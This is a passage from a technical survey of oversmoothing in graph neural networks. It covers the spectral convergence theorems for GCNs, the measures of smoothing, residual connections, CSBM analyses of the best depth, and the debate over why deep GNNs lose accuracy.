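Li, Han and Wu (2018), in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, proved the linear result and first drew attention to oversmoothing in GCNs. Take a connected graph with self-loops, and let $u_1, \dots, u_n$ be orthonormal eigenvectors of the propagation matrix $S$. Order them by the size of their eigenvalues, so that $\mu_1 = 1$ and $|\mu_2|$ is the largest of the remaining sizes. Each multiplication by $S$ multiplies the $i$-th component of a signal by $\mu_i$, so

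$$S^k x = (u_1^\top x)\,u_1 + \sum_{i \ge 2} \mu_i^k\, (u_i^\top x)\,u_i.$$

A graph with self-loops cannot be bipartite, so every eigenvalue in the sum lies strictly between −1 and 1. The sum therefore has length at most $|\mu_2|^k \|x\|$ and goes to zero as $k$ grows. In the limit, the output depends on the input only through the number $u_1^\top x$. On a disconnected graph, the same happens within each connected component.

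Li and colleagues illustrated the effect on a karate club's social network, which has 34 people, 78 ties and two classes. They passed the network through untrained GCNs with random weights and one to five layers, and plotted each node's two output features. Two layers separated the classes fairly well, but with three or more layers, points from the two classes mixed.

### Two different limits

The GCN's symmetric normalisation leads to features proportional to the square root of degree. With $\tilde d_i$ for the degree of node $i$ including its self-loop, the limit is

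$$(S^k x)_i \;\to\; \sqrt{\tilde d_i}\;\frac{\sum_j \sqrt{\tilde d_j}\,x_j}{\sum_j \tilde d_j}.$$

Row averaging uses $P = \tilde D^{-1}\tilde A$ instead, which replaces each node's features by the plain mean of its own and its neighbours' features. Since $P^k = \tilde D^{-1/2} S^k \tilde D^{1/2}$, it has the same eigenvalues as $S$ and converges at the same rate, but every node ends with the same value:

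$$(P^k x)_i \;\to\; \frac{\sum_j \tilde d_j\, x_j}{\sum_j \tilde d_j}.$$

The difference between the two limits can be large. In Cora, the paper with the most neighbours has 168. In the first limit, its features are about nine times as large as those of a paper in the same component with only one neighbour. In the second limit, the two papers have equal features.

Confusing the limits has led to mistakes. Li and colleagues' theorem has $D^{-1/2}$ in the symmetric limit, although their text correctly gives the square root of the degree. In *Backward Oversmoothing*, Keriven (2025) points out a more serious mistake in a 2024 proof by Park and Kim about gradients in deep GNNs. They used the symmetric matrix but claimed it makes all nodes identical. Switching to row averaging does not easily repair the proof, because $P$ is usually not symmetric and gradients involve its transpose.

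Experiments can go wrong in the same way. A survey by Rusch and colleagues measured unscaled differences between neighbours in a GCN and found that they approached zero. In theory, a GCN should approach the degree pattern, where these differences are zero only if all degrees are equal. In *The Oversmoothing Fallacy*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) attribute the result to the features themselves shrinking to zero, which satisfies both limits.

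### Adding weights and ReLU

In *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification*, Oono and Suzuki (2019) extended the result to GCN layers with weights and ReLU. They measured the distance between the features and the smooth subspace, which contains all features that follow the $\sqrt{\tilde d_i}$ pattern. Let $s$ be the largest spectral norm among the layers' weight matrices, where a matrix's spectral norm is the most it can stretch a vector. Each part of a layer has a limited effect on the distance.

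1. Aggregation multiplies the distance by at most $|\mu_2|$, because it leaves the smooth part in place and shrinks every other component at least that much.
2. The weights multiply the distance by at most $s$, since they move no component to another frequency.
3. ReLU never increases the distance.

The last step is to show that ReLU does not increase a feature column's distance from the span of $u_1$. We can split the column as $x = x^+ - x^-$, where $x^+$ is the output of ReLU, and define $a = u_1^\top x^+$ and $b = u_1^\top x^-$. Both are nonnegative because all entries of $u_1$ are positive. The squared distance is $\|x\|^2 - (a-b)^2$ before ReLU and $\|x^+\|^2 - a^2$ after it. ReLU therefore lowers it by $\|x^-\|^2 - b^2 + 2ab$, which cannot be negative because $b \le \|x^-\|$ and $a, b \ge 0$.

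Together, the three steps give

$$\mathrm{dist}\big(H^{(k)}\big) \le \big(s|\mu_2|\big)^k\, \mathrm{dist}\big(H^{(0)}\big).$$

Suppose $|\mu_2| = 0.9$. With $s = 1.05$, each layer multiplies the distance by at most 0.945, so at most about 0.35% of it remains after 100 layers. With $s = 1.2$, the factor is 1.08, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the distance shrinks. The threshold is $s = 1/|\mu_2| \approx 1.11$.

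On real citation graphs, the theorem covers far fewer neural networks. Oono and Suzuki found that it is informative there only for $s$ between 1 and about 1.0036, which corresponds to $|\mu_2| \approx 0.9964$. Below $s = 1$, the features shrink to zero with or without a graph. Even at $s = 1$, the bound allows 70% of the initial distance to remain after 100 layers, and it takes almost 1,300 layers to guarantee that less than 1% is left. To test the theory, they added random edges to Cora until the threshold rose to 1.11, then trained a three-layer GCN on this noisy version. During training, $s$ stayed above the threshold, so the network did not satisfy the theorem's condition.

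*A Note on Over-Smoothing for Graph Neural Networks* (Cai and Wang, 2020) gives a simpler proof that tracks the Dirichlet energy instead of the distance. The energy is a sum of squares, so a layer multiplies it by at most $(s|\mu_2|)^2$. ReLU cannot increase the energy because it never increases the difference between two numbers and it commutes with division by $\sqrt{\tilde d_i}$. The proof also covers leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, because it has both properties. Sigmoid and tanh do not commute with the division, so the proof covers them only if all degrees are equal.

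Their lemma on aggregation needs a correction. It bounds the remaining energy by a fraction $(1-\lambda)^2$ of the original, where $\lambda$ is the smallest non-zero frequency. Consider two groups of three nodes, with every node joined to all three nodes in the other group. With self-loops, the frequencies are 0, ¾ and 3/2. The lemma's bound is therefore 1/16, but a signal that is $+1$ on one group and $-1$ on the other keeps ¼ of its energy. Replacing $1-\lambda$ with the largest value of $|1-\lambda|$ over the non-zero frequencies, which is $|\mu_2|$, corrects the lemma.

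### Row averaging with a nonlinearity

According to Keriven, nobody has proved the corresponding result for row averaging with a nonlinearity. His theorem assumes that $P$ shrinks every signal with mean zero. A symmetric averaging matrix does this if its eigenvalues other than 1 are all smaller than 1 in absolute value, but a matrix that is not symmetric can lengthen a signal even when all its eigenvalues are small. Keriven found several datasets where this assumption fails and the features still seemed to become identical exponentially fast.

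On undirected graphs a different way of measuring distance closes this gap. Let $m$ be the degree-weighted mean of the node features $x_i$, and let

$$V = \sum_i \tilde d_i\, \|x_i - m\|^2.$$

Multiplying each node's features by $\sqrt{\tilde d_i}$ turns $P$ into the symmetric matrix $S$, so averaging multiplies $\sqrt V$ by at most $|\mu_2|$, and the weights multiply it by at most $s$. An activation $\sigma$ that never increases the difference between two numbers, such as ReLU, tanh or the sigmoid, cannot increase $V$ either, because the weighted squared distances from $\sigma(m)$ add up to at most $V$ and their sum is smallest around the new mean. The rate is therefore $s|\mu_2|$ again. This would explain what Keriven saw, since his experiments used averaging over neighbours. The argument does not work for averaging matrices that no such rescaling makes symmetric, which is generally the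 case in directed graphs, and Keriven's remark still applies there.

Biases also affect the two kinds of normalisation differently. A bias adds the same number to a given feature at every node, which changes neither $V$ nor the differences between nodes. In a GCN, however, this shift generally moves features away from the $\sqrt{\tilde d_i}$ pattern, so Oono and Suzuki's theorem does not extend to GCN layers with biases.

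### What the measures miss

A network outside the guarantee may still oversmooth, depending on how oversmoothing is measured. Suppose every node has one positive feature and every layer has the weight 1.2, so that ReLU has no effect, and let $|\mu_2| = 0.9$ as before. The distance from the smooth subspace can then grow by a factor of 1.08 per layer, to about 2,200 times its initial value after 100 layers. But the smooth part grows by a factor of 1.2 per layer, so the ratio of the distance to the smooth part falls to about 0.003% of its initial value.

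Cai and Wang concede in a footnote that "over-smoothing" is a misnomer, because they proved that the energy falls, not that it falls relative to the size of the features. Di Giovanni, Rowbottom and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding convolution on graphs via energies*, therefore divide the Dirichlet energy by the squared size of the features. This gives the average frequency of the features, which does not change when all of them are scaled by the same factor.

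The absolute measures can also indicate oversmoothing when no graph is involved. Park and colleagues took untrained 128-layer networks with 32 features per layer and removed one operation at a time. Three common measures fell almost as fast without aggregation as in the full network, but much more slowly without the activation. Histograms showed that the features had collapsed to zero within the first few layers.

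The initial weights account for most of this. Park and colleagues used Glorot initialisation, which on average preserves the squared size of the features in a linear layer of constant width. ReLU then removes about half of that squared size in every layer. He initialisation compensates by doubling the variance of the weights, and the measures fell far more slowly with it. The spectral norm $s$ of a random Glorot matrix of this width is close to 2, so the theorem does not guarantee that the distance goes to zero, even though it does. The norm measures the most that a matrix can stretch any vector, and the matrix stretches a typical vector much less.

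| Measure | Indicates smoothing when | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the $\sqrt{\tilde d_i}$ pattern | features approach that pattern | Whether they simply shrink to zero |
| Normalised Dirichlet energy | features agree across edges after degree scaling | The same, and differences between weakly connected communities |
| Distance from the mean, or unscaled edge differences | all nodes become identical | The GCN's own limit, unless all degrees are equal |
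| Dirichlet energy divided by squared size | the lowest frequency dominates | Small differences that a classifier could still use |
| Rank of the feature matrix | all features become multiples of one pattern | Which pattern it is |

The energy tracks the distance closely on some graphs but not on others. It lies between $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ times the squared distance, where $\lambda_2$ is the smallest non-zero frequency. On Cora with self-loops, $\lambda_2$ is about 0.0036, so the energy can be almost 280 times smaller than the squared distance. Features that clearly separate two communities can have very little energy if few edges join the communities. *Measuring Over-smoothing beyond Dirichlet energy* (2025) makes the related objection that the energy captures only first-order differences, and proposes a family of measures that includes higher-order ones.

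Rank is the most general of these measures. Roth and Liebig (2023), in *Rank Collapse Causes Over-Smoothing and Over-Correlation in Graph Neural Networks*, showed that as depth increases, the features become dominated by a small set of patterns that depends on the aggregation matrix but not on the weights. Oversmoothing is the special case in which the surviving pattern is smooth. *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026) explains that several patterns survive if several eigenvalues share the largest absolute value. For example, a connected bipartite graph without self-loops has eigenvalues 1 and −1. The same work explains why a network's features can become copies of each other even when the usual measures detect no oversmoothing.

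### How networks escape

Weights with negative eigenvalues can favour high frequencies, but only together with a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. Di Giovanni and colleagues analysed the linear layer $X' = X + SXW$ with a symmetric weight matrix $W$ and no self-loops. Where a frequency $\lambda$ meets an eigenvalue $\omega$ of $W$, the layer multiplies the component by

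$$1 + \omega(1-\lambda).$$

A positive eigenvalue $\omega$ of $W$ amplifies frequencies below 1, and a negative one amplifies those above 1. Suppose the highest frequency is 1.5 and $W$ has the eigenvalues −1 and 0.3. The highest frequency then grows by a factor of $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$ per layer, while the lowest grows by a factor of at most $1 + 0.3 = 1.3$, so the highest frequency eventually dominates.

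Without the residual connection, the factor is $\omega(1-\lambda)$. For $\omega = -1$, its size is 1 at frequency 0 and 0.5 at frequency 1.5. The negative weight flips the sign of the smooth pattern but does not weaken it. Di Giovanni and colleagues proved that without the residual connection, the lowest frequency dominates this layer for almost every input on a connected graph that is not bipartite. They have no equally exact result for nonlinear layers.

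Domination by the highest frequency, called over-sharpening, is little better than oversmoothing. All features still become multiples of a single eigenvector, and most of the input is lost. The Dirichlet energy is high in this case, so the loss can be detected from the rank of the feature matrix but not from the energy.

A residual connection can also help by limiting the total amount of smoothing. With $\omega = 1$ in every layer it merely slows the process: a pattern with $\mu = 0.9$ shrinks by $1.9/2 = 0.95$ per layer relative to the smooth one, instead of by 0.9. The features also grow quickly. Keriven notes that their size can scale like $(1+s)^k$, so designers usually have to start with weights of order $1/k$ in a network of $k$ layers. With $\omega = 1/k$, the factor over the whole linear network is

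$$\Big(1 + \frac{1-\lambda}{k}\Big)^k \approx e^{1-\lambda}.$$

Frequency 1 then ends up $e \approx 2.7$ times weaker than frequency 0, however many layers there are. Adding depth no longer removes it.

Epping, René and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks Do Not Always Oversmooth*, found that GCNs can avoid oversmoothing without residual connections. They studied GCNs with infinitely many features per layer and random weights of variance $\sigma_w^2$ divided by the number of features. The rows of their propagation matrix, $I - (g/d_{\max})L$ with $g$ between 0 and 1, sum to one, so if all nodes have identical features, they stay identical. A small difference between nodes dies out if $\sigma_w^2$ is below a critical value, but above that value it grows until the activation function stops it.

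In a test on a CSBM graph with 100 nodes, all nodes converged to the same features at $\sigma_w^2 = 1.3$. At $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ they did not, and nodes in different communities ended up further apart than nodes in the same one. Simulated networks with 200 features per layer agreed with the theory. At great depth, however, the distances between nodes depend on the graph and the settings, and no longer on the initial features. Information about the input reaches deep layers only near the critical value.

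The shape of the activation also matters. Epping and colleagues' theory allows other activations, but their experiments used a smooth one that levels off at −1 and 1. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every weight matrix by $c > 0$ multiplies the features after $k$ layers by $c^k$ and leaves their relative differences unchanged. Larger initial weights can therefore prevent oversmoothing by an absolute measure but not by a relative one.

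### The spectral gap and bottlenecks

The spectral gap $\lambda_2$ usually sets the speed of smoothing, because the slowest pattern to disappear has $\mu = 1 - \lambda_2$ unless a large negative eigenvalue outlasts it. The gap also limits how narrow a bottleneck can be. A bottleneck is a small set of edges that all information between two large parts of the graph has to cross. Split a connected graph into two parts with equal total degree, and let $q$ be the fraction of edges between them. A signal of $+\sqrt{d_i}$ on one part and $-\sqrt{d_i}$ on the other has average frequency $2q$, by the same calculation as for labels and homophily. It is orthogonal to the smoothest pattern, so

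$$\lambda_2 \le 2q.$$

A wide gap thus guarantees that many edges cross every such split. If only 50 of 10,000 edges cross, the gap is at most 0.01, and the slowest pattern keeps more than a third of its size after 100 rounds of linear propagation. Having so few crossing edges slows the spread of information between the two parts and also preserves the difference between them.

Adding edges tends to widen the gap and speed up smoothing. Oono and Suzuki added random edges to Cora, which lowered $|\mu_2|$ from about 0.996 to about 0.90. They also proved that on large random graphs that are not too sparse, the threshold for $s$ grows roughly with the square root of the average degree divided by the logarithm of the number of nodes. Cai and Wang deleted between 10% and 90% of the edges of several graphs, which raised the Dirichlet energy of their test signals in nearly all cases, with some exceptions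 on Cora and Citeseer. This result is weaker than it looks because they built the signals from low frequencies, and a signal that is smooth on one graph is likely to be less smooth on an altered one.

Jamadandi and colleagues argued in 2024 that deleting edges can relieve bottlenecks and smoothing at the same time, although the two aims seem to conflict. A graph with four nodes shows how this is possible. A hub has three neighbours, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with an extra edge between $a$ and $b$, and every node has a self-loop. The spectral gap is 0.44. Deleting the extra edge widens it to 0.5, because $a$ and $b$ now give more weight to the hub, their only link to $c$.

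The deletion also keeps $a$ and $b$ different for longer. With the extra edge, both nodes average over the same three nodes and become identical after one step. Without it, their difference only halves at each step. If $a$ and $b$ belong to different classes, both effects of the deletion help. However, the final convergence becomes slightly faster, as $|\mu_2|$ falls from 0.56 to 0.5.

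## How much smoothing helps classification before it hurts

The convergence theorems explain why many averaging steps erase the differences between nodes, but not why the first few steps improve accuracy. Averaging reduces the noise within each class, the benefit NT and Maehara described, but also pulls the class means together. Both effects are simple enough to calculate on the CSBM.

### One step of averaging

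Take two classes of equal size, with mean features $+1$ and $-1$ and independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Every node has $d$ neighbours, and a fraction $h$ of them share its class. Now replace each node's feature by the average over its neighbours. For a node in the first class, the new mean is

$$h\cdot 1 + (1-h)\cdot(-1) = 2h-1,$$

and for a node in the second class it is $-(2h-1)$. Averaging therefore multiplies the gap between the classes by $2h-1$, which equals $(p-q)/(p+q)$ on the CSBM. The noise becomes an average of $d$ independent terms, so its variance falls to $\sigma^2/d$. The error depends on the ratio of the class mean to the standard deviation of the noise, and this ratio grows if

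$$\kappa = (2h-1)^2\, d > 1.$$

The filter description predicts the same factor, since $2h-1$ is the response $1-\lambda$ at the labels' average frequency, $\lambda = 2(1-h)$.

Suppose $\sigma = 2$, so that a threshold at zero misclassifies 31% of the nodes before any averaging. With $h = 0.8$ and 10 neighbours, averaging shrinks the means to $\pm0.6$ but reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.63, so the error drops to 17%. With $h = 0.5$, both means become 0 and the signal is lost, however many neighbours each node has. With $h = 0.1$, the first class has mean $-0.8$, and a classifier that learns this sign flip from labelled nodes misclassifies only 10%. In this model, averaging fails when edges are unrelated to labels but still helps under strong heterophily.

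The calculation simplifies the CSBM slightly by fixing the number of same-class neighbours, which in the CSBM varies from node to node. This variation adds $4h(1-h)/d$ to the variance and raises the error in the first example from 17% to 19%. A GCN's self-loops change the factor $2h-1$ to $7/11$ for $h=0.8$ and to $-7/11$ for $h=0.1$. The error becomes 15% in both cases, which is lower than without self-loops on the first graph but higher on the second.

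Baranwal and colleagues turned the one-step calculation into a theorem about linear separability, meaning that a flat boundary can separate the labelled nodes of the two classes without error. They proved that one averaging step reduces the distance between class means needed for linear separability by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. They assumed that $p$ and $q$ are well above $\log^2 n/n$ on a graph of $n$ nodes and that $(p-q)/(p+q)$ does not shrink as the graph grows. Under these assumptions $\kappa$ grows without limit, so the theorem covers only graphs on which an averaging step is very likely to help. They also proved that a classifier trained on one such graph works on another with different edge probabilities, if the features follow the same distribution.

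### Several steps

After $k$ steps, the gap between the classes is $(2h-1)^k$ times its original size. If all degrees are equal, the noise variance is $\sigma^2 R(2k)$, where $R(2k)$ is the random-walk return probability from NT and Maehara's bound. $R(2k)$ falls quickly while each step brings in new nodes, but it cannot fall below $1/n$, its value for an average over the whole graph.

The table continues the first example on a random graph of 10,000 nodes with few short cycles, where each node has exactly 8 neighbours in its own class and 2 in the other. The threshold stays at zero.

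| Steps | Class means | Standard deviation of noise | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | 2.00 | 31% |
| 1 | ±0.60 | 0.63 | 17% |
| 2 | ±0.36 | 0.28 | 10% |
| 5 | ±0.078 | 0.041 | 3% |
| 7 | ±0.028 | 0.022 | 11% |
| 9 | ±0.010 | 0.020 | 31% |
| 12 | ±0.002 | 0.020 | 46% |

Five steps are best, and nine are no better than none.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, named the two effects denoising and mixing and proved bounds for both on the CSBM. They assumed linear layers, $p > q$, and enough edges to make the graph connected. The noise reaches its floor of $\sigma^2/n$ after at most about $\log n/\log\log n$ steps, when each node has effectively averaged over the whole graph. After that, only mixing continues. They give 8 steps for a million nodes, which matches the formula with base-10 logarithms; natural logarithms give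 5. The theorem does not specify a constant factor, so neither number predicts the actual step count. In simulations with 2,000 nodes, however, their more detailed bounds predicted the best depth accurately.

The increase in error after five steps depends on the fixed threshold, which Wu and colleagues also assume. Once the noise reaches its floor, it is almost the same at every node, because every node has averaged over the same graph. Subtracting the mean over all nodes removes this shared noise, which in the example would reduce the error after nine steps from 31% to 0.07%. The features still contain the class information, but the differences between classes are small compared with the shared noise. Wu and colleagues' trained classifiers nevertheless lost accuracy with depth, perhaps because their communities were weaker or because training could not use such small differences.

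Wu and colleagues also analysed APPNP, a network that mixes a fraction $\alpha$ of the original features back in at every step. In the example with $\alpha = 0.1$, the gap never falls below 22% of its original size. But this mixing also brings back the node's own noise, and at great depth the error settles at about 17%, no better than after a single step of plain averaging. This agrees with their simulations, where APPNP lost less accuracy with depth but had lower peak accuracy than plain averaging on large graphs and those with strong communities.

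*Not too little, not too much* (Keriven, 2022) proves that a finite number of smoothing steps can be better than both none and infinitely many. It uses a different random graph, in which each node has a hidden position, nearby nodes have heavier edges, and the observed features show only part of the position. The predictor is linear ridge regression on the averaged features. For classification, one step cuts the variance within each class to about a quarter while the class means barely move. The proof requires well-separated hidden positions and a number of nodes that grows exponentially with the dimension of those positions. It establishes an improvement only for the first step, so it shows that a best depth exists but gives no formula for it.

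His regression example has a different mechanism. Averaging multiplies the variance $v$ of the positions in a given direction by about $(1+1/v)^{-2}$, so a variance of 2 becomes 0.89 and a variance of ½ becomes 0.06. The smaller the variance, the faster it shrinks. This helps if the target depends on the direction with the larger variance, but every step can make the prediction worse if the target depends on the direction with the smaller variance.

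### Many steps and one trained layer

Duranthon and Zdeborová (2025), in *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks*, went beyond bounds and calculated the test accuracy of a trained network. Its predictions are

$$\hat y = \mathrm{sign}\big((\bar A + cI)^K X w\big).$$

The matrix $\bar A$ is the adjacency matrix after subtracting the average edge density from every entry and rescaling. The model applies $K$ convolution steps, each with a residual connection of strength $c$, but training adjusts only the list of weights $w$. Subtracting the density removes the constant pattern and therefore the shared offset that caused the errors in the table.

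The data come from a CSBM with two classes, in which the numbers of nodes and features grow in proportion. Edges are directed, so links from $i$ to $j$ and from $j$ to $i$ are separate random events. Duranthon and Zdeborová measure the graph's signal strength by a quantity whose square is $\kappa$ when the degree is small compared with $n$.

#### The replica method

In the limit of infinite size, the accuracy no longer depends on which random graph the model produces. Duranthon and Zdeborová used the replica method from statistical physics to find this limiting accuracy. They defined $Z$ as an integral over all weights $w$, in which weights with a low training loss count most. The average of $\log Z$ over random data determines the accuracy, but it is hard to compute. The average of $Z^r$ is easier to compute when $r$ is a whole number, because it describes $r$ copies of the network trained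 on the same data. They computed this average for whole $r$, extended the formula to $r = 0$, and took the derivative there, which equals the average of $\log Z$.

The result is a closed set of equations for a few quantities, such as the correlation between labels and features after each step. The extension to $r=0$ is not rigorous, but the predictions agreed with simulations on graphs with 10,000 nodes and average degree 30.

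#### Why one step is not enough

With squared loss and no residual connection, the predicted error is

$$\Phi(-\sqrt{\kappa}\,q),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $q$ is the correlation between the labels and the features after $K-1$ steps. The last step is in effect a vote among neighbours, and $q$ measures how reliable the voters are.

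As $\kappa$ grows, the lowest error achievable by any algorithm falls roughly like $e^{-\kappa}$. Duranthon and Zdeborová call the coefficient of $\kappa$ in the exponent the learning rate, which is unrelated to the step size used in training. A single step combines the neighbours' raw features, so $q$ stays below 1 however strong the graph signal is. With two steps, the first makes the neighbours' features reliable and the second combines them, so $q$ approaches 1.

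The error then falls like $e^{-\kappa/2}$, which is half the optimal rate, because the network uses each edge in only one direction. Adding the transpose to the adjacency matrix lets it use both directions and doubles $\kappa$. On this symmetrised graph, the network reaches the optimal rate with two steps but not with one. If the original graph is undirected, the optimal error itself falls like $e^{-\kappa/2}$, and symmetrising does not improve it.

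#### Depth without oversmoothing

The optimal rate applies only to very informative graphs. At moderate $\kappa$, a third step still improves accuracy, and the effect of further steps depends on the residual strength $c$.

If $c$ stays fixed as $K$ grows, the network oversmooths. Its output becomes proportional to the leading eigenvector of $\bar A$ whatever the weights are, so the node features no longer matter. On the directed graph, the error approaches $\Phi(-\sqrt{\kappa-1})$ if $\kappa > 1$ and 50% otherwise. For $\kappa = 2.25$ the limit is 13%, so an oversmoothed network can still classify well from the graph alone. Duranthon and Zdeborová attribute the difference from earlier theories mainly to removing the constant pattern.

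If $c$ grows in proportion to the depth, as $c = K/t$, then after rescaling

$$\Big(I + \frac{t}{K}\bar A\Big)^K \to e^{t\bar A}.$$

This is the same kind of limit as for residual connections with weights of order $1/k$. $t$ sets the total amount of smoothing, and extra steps only change the shape of the response, from a straight line at $K=1$ towards an exponential. When Duranthon and Zdeborová tuned $t$ at each depth, the predicted accuracy kept rising with $K$. About 16 steps came close to the limit, provided $t$ was not too large.

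If the features are informative, the best amount of smoothing $t$ is finite, and it gets smaller the more informative they are. On heterophilic graphs the best $t$ is negative, so the network should sharpen differences between neighbours. A little smoothing helps even if the features are pure noise, presumably because random features act as identifiers that let the network pass labels from training nodes to their neighbours.

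On the symmetrised graph, the infinitely deep network came within a few percentage points of the Bayes-optimal accuracy in many of the settings tested. Bayes-optimal accuracy is the best that any algorithm can achieve, even if it knows the parameters of the random graph. The network did much worse when the graph was weak and the features were strong. Unlabelled nodes then form visible clusters in feature space, which a classifier that learns only from labelled nodes cannot fully exploit.

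These results show that depth need not hurt, but only for a simplified GCN with no nonlinearities or trained weights between steps. The classes are balanced, all nodes have similar expected degrees, and the reported accuracies use the best possible settings for $t$ and the regularisation. Subtracting the density also requires an average over the whole graph, which ordinary message passing between neighbours does not provide.

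### Sparse graphs

Baranwal (2026), in *The Value of Depth in Message Passing on Sparse Graphs*, studied graphs whose average degree stays bounded as they grow. He replaced plain averaging with a fixed rule that adds up evidence from all nodes within a given distance and weakens it by about $2h-1$ per step. The value of depth again depends on $\kappa$. He proved that the error converges geometrically when $\kappa < 1$, so all layers beyond a certain depth together make almost no difference. When $\kappa > 1$, each layer multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio of the evidence by about $\kappa$, although his bound on the error is informative only for $\kappa > 17$.

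Simulations with an average degree of 3 fill part of this gap. Classifying from features alone gave an error of 27.4%. At $\kappa = 0.65$, the error fell to 22.2% with two layers and then rose to 23.7% with six. At $\kappa = 2.25$, it fell to 7.0% with four layers and then rose to 7.5% with six. The threshold was not visible at practical depths, since the curves for $\kappa = 0.95$, 1 and 1.05 looked almost the same up to eight layers.

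Baranwal attributes the small increases at the end to double counting. Two distant nodes that reach the target through the same neighbour provide overlapping evidence, but the rule treats it as independent. The increases are not oversmoothing, because the rule gives distant nodes little weight. Exact belief propagation, which combines the evidence correctly at each node along the way, cannot get worse with depth. By six layers, its error was 2.3 percentage points lower than the rule's at $\kappa = 0.65$ and 2.6 points lower at $\kappa = 2.25$.

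### Giving neighbours different weights

Attention can slow down mixing by reducing the influence of neighbours from the other class. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial*, analysed a simple version on the CSBM. It gives weight $e^a$ to neighbours whose feature has the same sign as the node's own and $e^{-a}$ to the others, then scales the weights to sum to one. If all the signs match the classes, one step with $h=0.8$ and $a=1$ multiplies the class gap by 0.93, compared with 0.6 without attention.

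When features are noisy, many of the signs are wrong, so attention favours the wrong neighbours. Ma and colleagues therefore compare the feature noise, $\sigma$ divided by the class mean, with the structure noise, $1/(2h-1)$. Attention works better than plain averaging only when the structure noise is larger.

One attention layer provably classifies every node correctly if the ratio of class mean to noise grows faster than $\sqrt{\log n}$. This result is weak because a linear classifier on the features alone can do the same in that regime, as *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) notes. The result for several layers is more useful because it lowers the requirement to $\sqrt{\log n}/\sqrt[3]{n}$, where the features alone are far from sufficient.

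### Training weights at every step

Exact results for networks with weights between the steps are still missing. *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* lists only three works on the statistical performance of GNNs with learnt parameters on random graphs, and at least two of them concern linear GCNs.

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of such weights in simulations, starting with linear layers that have one feature each. Each weight is then a single number that scales the class gap and the noise equally, so in theory it cannot change the best achievable accuracy. However, networks that trained a weight in every layer fell to the accuracy of the raw features at a shallower depth than networks that trained only the final classifier. Widening the layers gradually eliminated this difference on CSBM graphs.

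On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, shallow networks performed equally well with and without weights in every layer. Beyond ten layers, the networks with weights were much less accurate, and making them wider no longer compensated. Both kinds of network apply the same averaging steps, so smoothing alone cannot explain why the networks with weights fail at much shallower depths. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of optimising deep networks.

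## Whether smoothing is what stops deep networks from learning

Adding layers to a plain GCN usually makes it less accurate. Park and colleagues recall that Kipf and Welling reported the best results on their citation graphs with two or three layers. After Li and colleagues described oversmoothing, most researchers blamed it for the loss of accuracy. The explanation is attractive because node features provably converge in the forward pass, at least when the weights are bounded, and no classifier can separate nodes with identical features. Arroyo, Barbero and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey on Over-smoothing and Over-squashing* that this was the accepted view until very recently. The newer view is that deep GNNs fail because training cannot adjust their weights, as happens in other deep networks built without precautions against this.

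### Evidence for the older view

Alisetti (2026), in *Laplacian-LoRA*, tested whether a weaker filter delays the failure on five graphs, using GCNs of 2 to 32 layers without residual connections or normalisation. A second, trained branch multiplied the GCN's response by a factor between 1 and 2 at every frequency. The modified networks were more accurate than plain GCNs at 8 and 16 layers, though both kinds had degraded by 32. Alisetti attributes the gain to slower smoothing. But the factor also exceeds 1 at frequency 0, so the branch enlarges the whole signal. If the factor were the same at all frequencies, it would leave the relative differences between nodes unchanged and would only stop the features from shrinking. The gain could therefore come from slower smoothing or from preventing this shrinkage.

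Zhang, Deidda and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?*, offer better evidence. They trained a separate network at each depth, with suitable initial weights, and found that accuracy often fell while the energy measures barely changed. The rank of the features fell along with accuracy. Exact rank is too coarse for this purpose, so they used continuous versions such as the numerical rank,

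$$\frac{\|X\|_F^2}{\|X\|_2^2},$$

which divides the total squared size of the features by the squared size of their largest single component. It equals 1 when all features are multiples of one pattern. They also proved that in a linear GCN with independent random weights, the smoothest pattern comes to dominate at the rate $|\mu_2|$, however large the weights are.

The link between rank and accuracy doesn't show whether low rank causes low accuracy. Zhang and colleagues find that activation functions, like aggregation, can lower the rank, and a deep network may have low rank simply because training has hardly changed it.

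### Two counterexamples

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and More*, reject the claim that oversmoothing is the default cause of lost accuracy. They cite an experiment from the survey by Rusch and colleagues in which GCNs lost accuracy with depth both with and without bias terms, but the Dirichlet energy collapsed only without them.

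This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a GCN with biases can lose all the information in its features without any collapse in energy. For example, a linear layer might replace $x$ by $\frac12 Sx + b$, with the same bias $b$ at every node. Each such layer at least halves the influence of the input, and the features converge to a pattern that depends only on the graph and the bias. That pattern generally has positive energy, even though it contains no information about the input.

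Their experiment on Cora has a similar problem. Doubling all the weights made a GCN's energy explode instead of collapse, but the energy divided by the squared size of the features stayed nearly flat with either set of weights. They conclude that the GCN was rescaling its features and not necessarily smoothing them. However, their formula uses unscaled differences between neighbours, and a GCN's limit is proportional to $\sqrt{\tilde d_i}$, which varies with node degree, so the ratio need not fall to zero when the GCN oversmooths. On a star with one hub and nine leaves, the ratio at that limit is 0.98. The ratio did fall for GAT and GraphSAGE, which average over neighbours and so approach a constant. These results are what one would expect if all three networks oversmooth.

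### Features that shrink to zero

Park and colleagues make the most direct case against the older view. Their measurements on untrained 128-layer networks covered GCNs and GATs on Cora and Chameleon, in four versions:

| Operations in each layer | Equivalent network | Fall in the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation, weights, ReLU | the full GCN or GAT | fast |
| Weights, ReLU | perceptron, no graph | about as fast |
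| Aggregation, weights | linear GNN | much slower |
| Aggregation | SGC without its classifier | much slower |

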